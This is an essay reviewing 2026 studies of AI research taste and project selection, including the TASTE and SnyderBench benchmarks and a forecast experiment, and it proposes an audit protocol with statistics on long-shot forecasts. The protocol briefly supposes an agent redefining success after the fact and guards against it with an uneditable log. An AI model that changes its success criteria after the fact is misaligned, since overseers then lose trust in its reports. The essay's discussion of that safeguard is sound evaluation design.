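*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of materials for solid-state batteries. A system can search for a material that conducts ions well, but a person has to decide whether conductivity matters more than stability or ease of manufacture. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), AI can estimate how much an answer would reduce scientific uncertainty, but can't decide which human needs come first. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, envisage scientists choosing the experiments while AI keeps a record linking each result to the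 hypothesis behind it.

Human review takes a lot of time. If three people each spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 proposals, the reviews take 500 hours. AI also influences people's judgment. Bisht and colleagues argue that AI tools pull researchers toward problems with plenty of data and something easy to measure.

Heidari and Mohseni accept that human judgment can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests, and would let people delegate many routine choices. For each question a team pursues, they want a named researcher who can give reasons for it and has real authority to reject the AI's proposals. That is reasonable for ten projects, but a researcher responsible for a thousand may just approve them all. Fujimura would let the AI choose the question and have people set only the research area, which makes the human choice small, explicit and testable.

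There is a much stronger case for letting people judge a project's value than its odds of success. People should decide whether a treatment for a rare disease is worth more than a better battery. But an experiment's chance of working, such as 1% or 3%, is a factual question, and a laboratory should use whichever forecaster is more accurate. In most comparisons, people and models only pick the better project, which combines the two judgments.

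### Ninety-two pairs of safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. A system built on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, scored it alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

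Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only 92 pairs. In each, one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Scores from researchers outside that discussion were higher for the same proposal 77% of the time, which is the study's estimate of expert accuracy.

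Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, scoring 48% at low reasoning effort and 60% at the highest. The other models scored between 41% and 59%. Each model's margin of error was roughly 10 percentage points, so only Fable 5 was better than chance, and narrowly.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed their judgments. The study team agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than two researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. One researcher's preferences also determined the correct answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, so the benchmark partly measures one person's taste.

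Some of the models' errors came from giving proposals too much credit for answering the research question, although the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 scored 31% when two proposals answered the same question and it could see that question, compared with 69% when the proposals answered different questions. Hiding the question raised five models' accuracy on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

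Other disagreements seem to come from different priorities. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers correlated at about 0.4 with the researchers' preferences, but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. The models could apparently recognise the novelty that researchers liked, but it had little effect on which proposals they preferred.

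The newest model with a published score is Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, at 51%. Later models such as Fable 5.2 don't seem to have scores yet.

### Choosing what to do next

Trehan and Chopra gave eight models 80 pairs of possible next steps for machine learning projects and asked them to pick one from each pair. The pairs come from 19 papers published between December 2025 and February 2026. One option in each pair was a direction the paper's authors had recommended, and the other was a plausible direction from a similar paper. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and its answer counted as agreement only if it chose the authors' direction both times.

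The models chose the researchers' direction both times in 45% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. They chose the other direction both times in 15% to 36.2% of pairs, or 169 cases in total. Trehan and Chopra reworded the question in four ways for these cases, and the models kept 66.9% to 80.5% of their preferences under each rewording. Most of the disagreements persisted even when the question asked which direction the original researchers would be more likely to choose, so they were not only due to the models giving their own preferences.

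In 35 of the 169 cases, the models chose to extend the work to larger scales or more settings rather than pursue a new method or application. That is often the more incremental choice, but the count doesn't adjust for how often each kind of option was available.

Ten people also tried 23 of the pairs, and 61% of their choices matched the authors'. Each person saw a pair in only one order, so guessing would give 50%. If each model answer is also counted separately, the published figures imply that the models chose the authors' direction between 59% and 67% of the time on average, so they agreed with the authors about as often as other people did.

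The models in this study, which include GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old. The recommendations in a paper's future work section are also an uncertain standard, since researchers may keep their best ideas out of it.

### What scientists are willing to pursue

The survey of 6,749 scientists that Evans drew on shows some of the biases in human choices. In the survey, reported in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), each scientist rated five AI-generated hypotheses on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how willing they were to pursue them.

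The scientists preferred hypotheses like their own, and they gave a hypothesis's probability about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty (coefficients of 0.31 and 0.12). Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue any of the hypotheses, although they did not rate them as less novel, feasible or probable. All the scientists knew that AI had written the hypotheses, so the highly cited ones may have been reluctant to use AI's ideas at all.

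Bao and colleagues interpret the weight scientists gave to probability as risk aversion. They may be right, since this preference was strongest in biology and medicine, where failed experiments are expensive. But a scientist who wanted only the highest average payoff would also care about probability, and a novel hypothesis isn't necessarily a valuable one. Nobody tested the hypotheses for the survey, so it can't show whether the scientists were too cautious.

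AI judges can't readily replace human ones. They placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while scientists gave weak ones low scores. A model trained on the scientists' ratings did better, picking the more novel of two biology hypotheses 69% of the time. For comparison, two conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time, though that is a different task. A laboratory that used such a model to choose projects would also copy the scientists' biases.

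### Better designs than questions

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested newer models, up to Claude Fable 5.2, in political science. Their benchmark, SnyderBench, compares AI proposals for studies of American politics with condensed versions of highly cited papers by the political economist Jim Snyder. Before writing their proposals, the 19 models read summaries of 22 of his papers. PhD candidates and AI graders then judged pairs of proposals without knowing which was Snyder's.

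The graders preferred GPT-4's study designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they preferred the designs of almost every model released in 2026 to his. They still preferred his questions to most of the models' questions. This suggests that the models' tactical taste has improved faster than their strategic taste, at least in this field.

However, the human graders did not consistently agree on the quality of the questions. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a question partly because a person asked it, or that quality may not be a meaningful concept in a field like politics. Snyder's highly cited papers are also a much higher standard than an ordinary researcher's plans.

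### What a disagreement can mean

Take the long shot that costs 1 to attempt and pays 100 if it works. An agent wants to attempt it and a reviewer does not. It is worth attempting if the chance of success is 3%, but not if it is 0.3%. The disagreement could have at least three causes:

| | Agent's estimate | Reviewer's estimate | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is wrong | 3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
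| The reviewer is wrong | 3% | 0.3% | 3% |
| The reviewer accepts less risk | 3% | 3% | 3% |

A benchmark that records only which project the agent and the reviewer each prefer would count the agent as wrong in all three cases. The agent and the reviewer may also disagree about whether success is worth 100.

Experts disagree with each other for similar reasons. Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements from the researchers' discussions by cause. In 32%, someone had misread the proposal or didn't know of earlier work, or both researchers found the text confusing. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of finishing the project.

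A scientist and an agent can tolerate different amounts of risk without either being wrong. A scientist who can pursue only one project in the next three years may sensibly refuse a 3% chance of success that a laboratory with a thousand attempts should take. Bao and colleagues asked scientists what they would pursue in their own work, so an agent that learned to match their answers could learn a level of caution better suited to a scientist's career than to the laboratory.

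### A check that separates the causes

To find out why an agent and its reviewers disagree, a laboratory could collect their estimates separately and then run some of the projects:

1. The agent states what result would count as success, how likely it is and how much it would be worth. It records these figures before any work starts, in a log it can't edit.
2. Several reviewers estimate the chance of success as a percentage. Separately, they rate the project's value on the assumption that it works. They don't see who wrote the proposal or what anyone else answered.
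3. The agent and the reviewers choose between invented gambles with stated odds, such as a 90% chance of 4 or a 3% chance of 100. Nobody has to estimate anything, so different answers reveal different tolerance for risk.
4. The laboratory runs projects that the agent and reviewers both favour, projects they disagree about, and a random sample of those that it would otherwise reject.
5. People who have not seen the estimates judge the results.

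The first step prevents the agent from redefining success afterwards. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule in its benchmark, where every proposal has to name the observation that would prove it wrong. The reviewers can still discuss their answers, as long as the laboratory keeps the original ones. In the *TASTE* study, high-confidence preferences agreed with those of outside researchers 68% of the time after a discussion, but 57% when Baig and colleagues averaged the partners' earlier scores instead.

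The outcomes show whether the agent or the reviewers estimated the chances of success more accurately, but not how much the laboratory should value a cure or a theorem. The people responsible for the laboratory's priorities should therefore settle disagreements about value. They should also decide how much risk to accept, since they bear the losses when projects fail. The reviewers need to examine only a sample of the agent's choices. If three reviewers each spend ten minutes on a proposal, checking 50 proposals out of 1,000 takes a combined 25 hours.

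Kanke's experiment is the closest working model. The six models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, gave each of their 415 proposed experiments a probability and a rank in advance, and the agents that ran the experiments attempted even the lowest-ranked ones. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a simple forecast based on how often other experiments had met their pass marks. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0, so lower is better.)

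The rankings were less impressive. In 38% of cases, the agents' first choice matched the experiment that AI auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. That was not clearly better than taking the experiment the agent had written first. First choices met their pass marks 47% of the time and last choices 29%, which suggests that the agents put safer experiments first.

Kanke's study had no human reviewers, and the AI auditors rated each experiment's value after seeing its result. The agents also knew that every experiment would run, so their rankings had no consequences. A laboratory would have to change all three conditions to learn how its agents choose when the budget is limited.

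### How little a few failures say

Long shots are hard to audit because nearly all of them fail whether the forecast was right or wrong. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the laboratory needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, because the chance that they all fail, 0.99^299, is then just under 5%.

| True chance of success | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of one success | Chance that 20 attempts all fail |
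|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 12% |
| 3% | 99 | 54% |
| 1% | 299 | 82% |
| 0.3% | 998 | 94% |

Twenty straight failures are therefore some evidence against a forecast of 10%, but hardly any against a forecast of 1%. The table's figures also hold only if the attempts are independent. If they all rest on the same mistaken idea, even 299 failures may be weak evidence about the agent's other long shots.

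One success doesn't settle much either. Suppose the agent gives each of 300 long shots a 3% chance and the reviewers give each a 1% chance. The agent expects nine successes and the reviewers three. If the laboratory sides with the agent when at least six succeed, it will do so 89% of the time if the agent is right and 8% of the time if the reviewers are. (The earlier figure of 1,500 projects was for comparing two different groups.)

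The Brier score isn't much help for long shots. If the true chance of success is 1%, an accurate forecast scores 0.0099 on average, and a forecast of 3%, which is three times too high, scores 0.0103. A comparison of the actual number of successes with the numbers the agent and the humans predicted is easier to interpret.

The sample of rejected projects has the same problem. Suppose a laboratory rejects 200 proposals, runs 20 of them at random, and one succeeds. The best estimate is that ten of the 200 would have succeeded, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 50.

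The expense depends on the field. Kanke's experiments cost about $3 each, including the agent's time spent proposing them, so running 299 of them would cost about $900. At $282 each, the average for the best model in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, they would cost about $84,000. In either case, three reviewers who each spent ten minutes on every proposal would need about 150 hours in total.

Breaking a forecast into stages can reduce the number of full attempts needed. Suppose the agent thinks a long shot has a 30% chance of passing a small pilot and a 10% chance of success if it passes, for an overall chance of 3%. If both figures are right, 97 pilots should produce about 29 projects that deserve a full attempt, with a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Without pilots, the laboratory would need 99 full attempts for the same chance. The pilots also test the 30% estimate much sooner.

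Laboratories could also pool their results. Bisht and colleagues recommend a central repository where researchers register AI-generated hypotheses before testing them. If ten laboratories each registered 30 comparable long shots and reported every failure, they would have enough attempts to tell fairly reliably whether a 3% or a 1% forecast was more accurate, which none of them could do alone.
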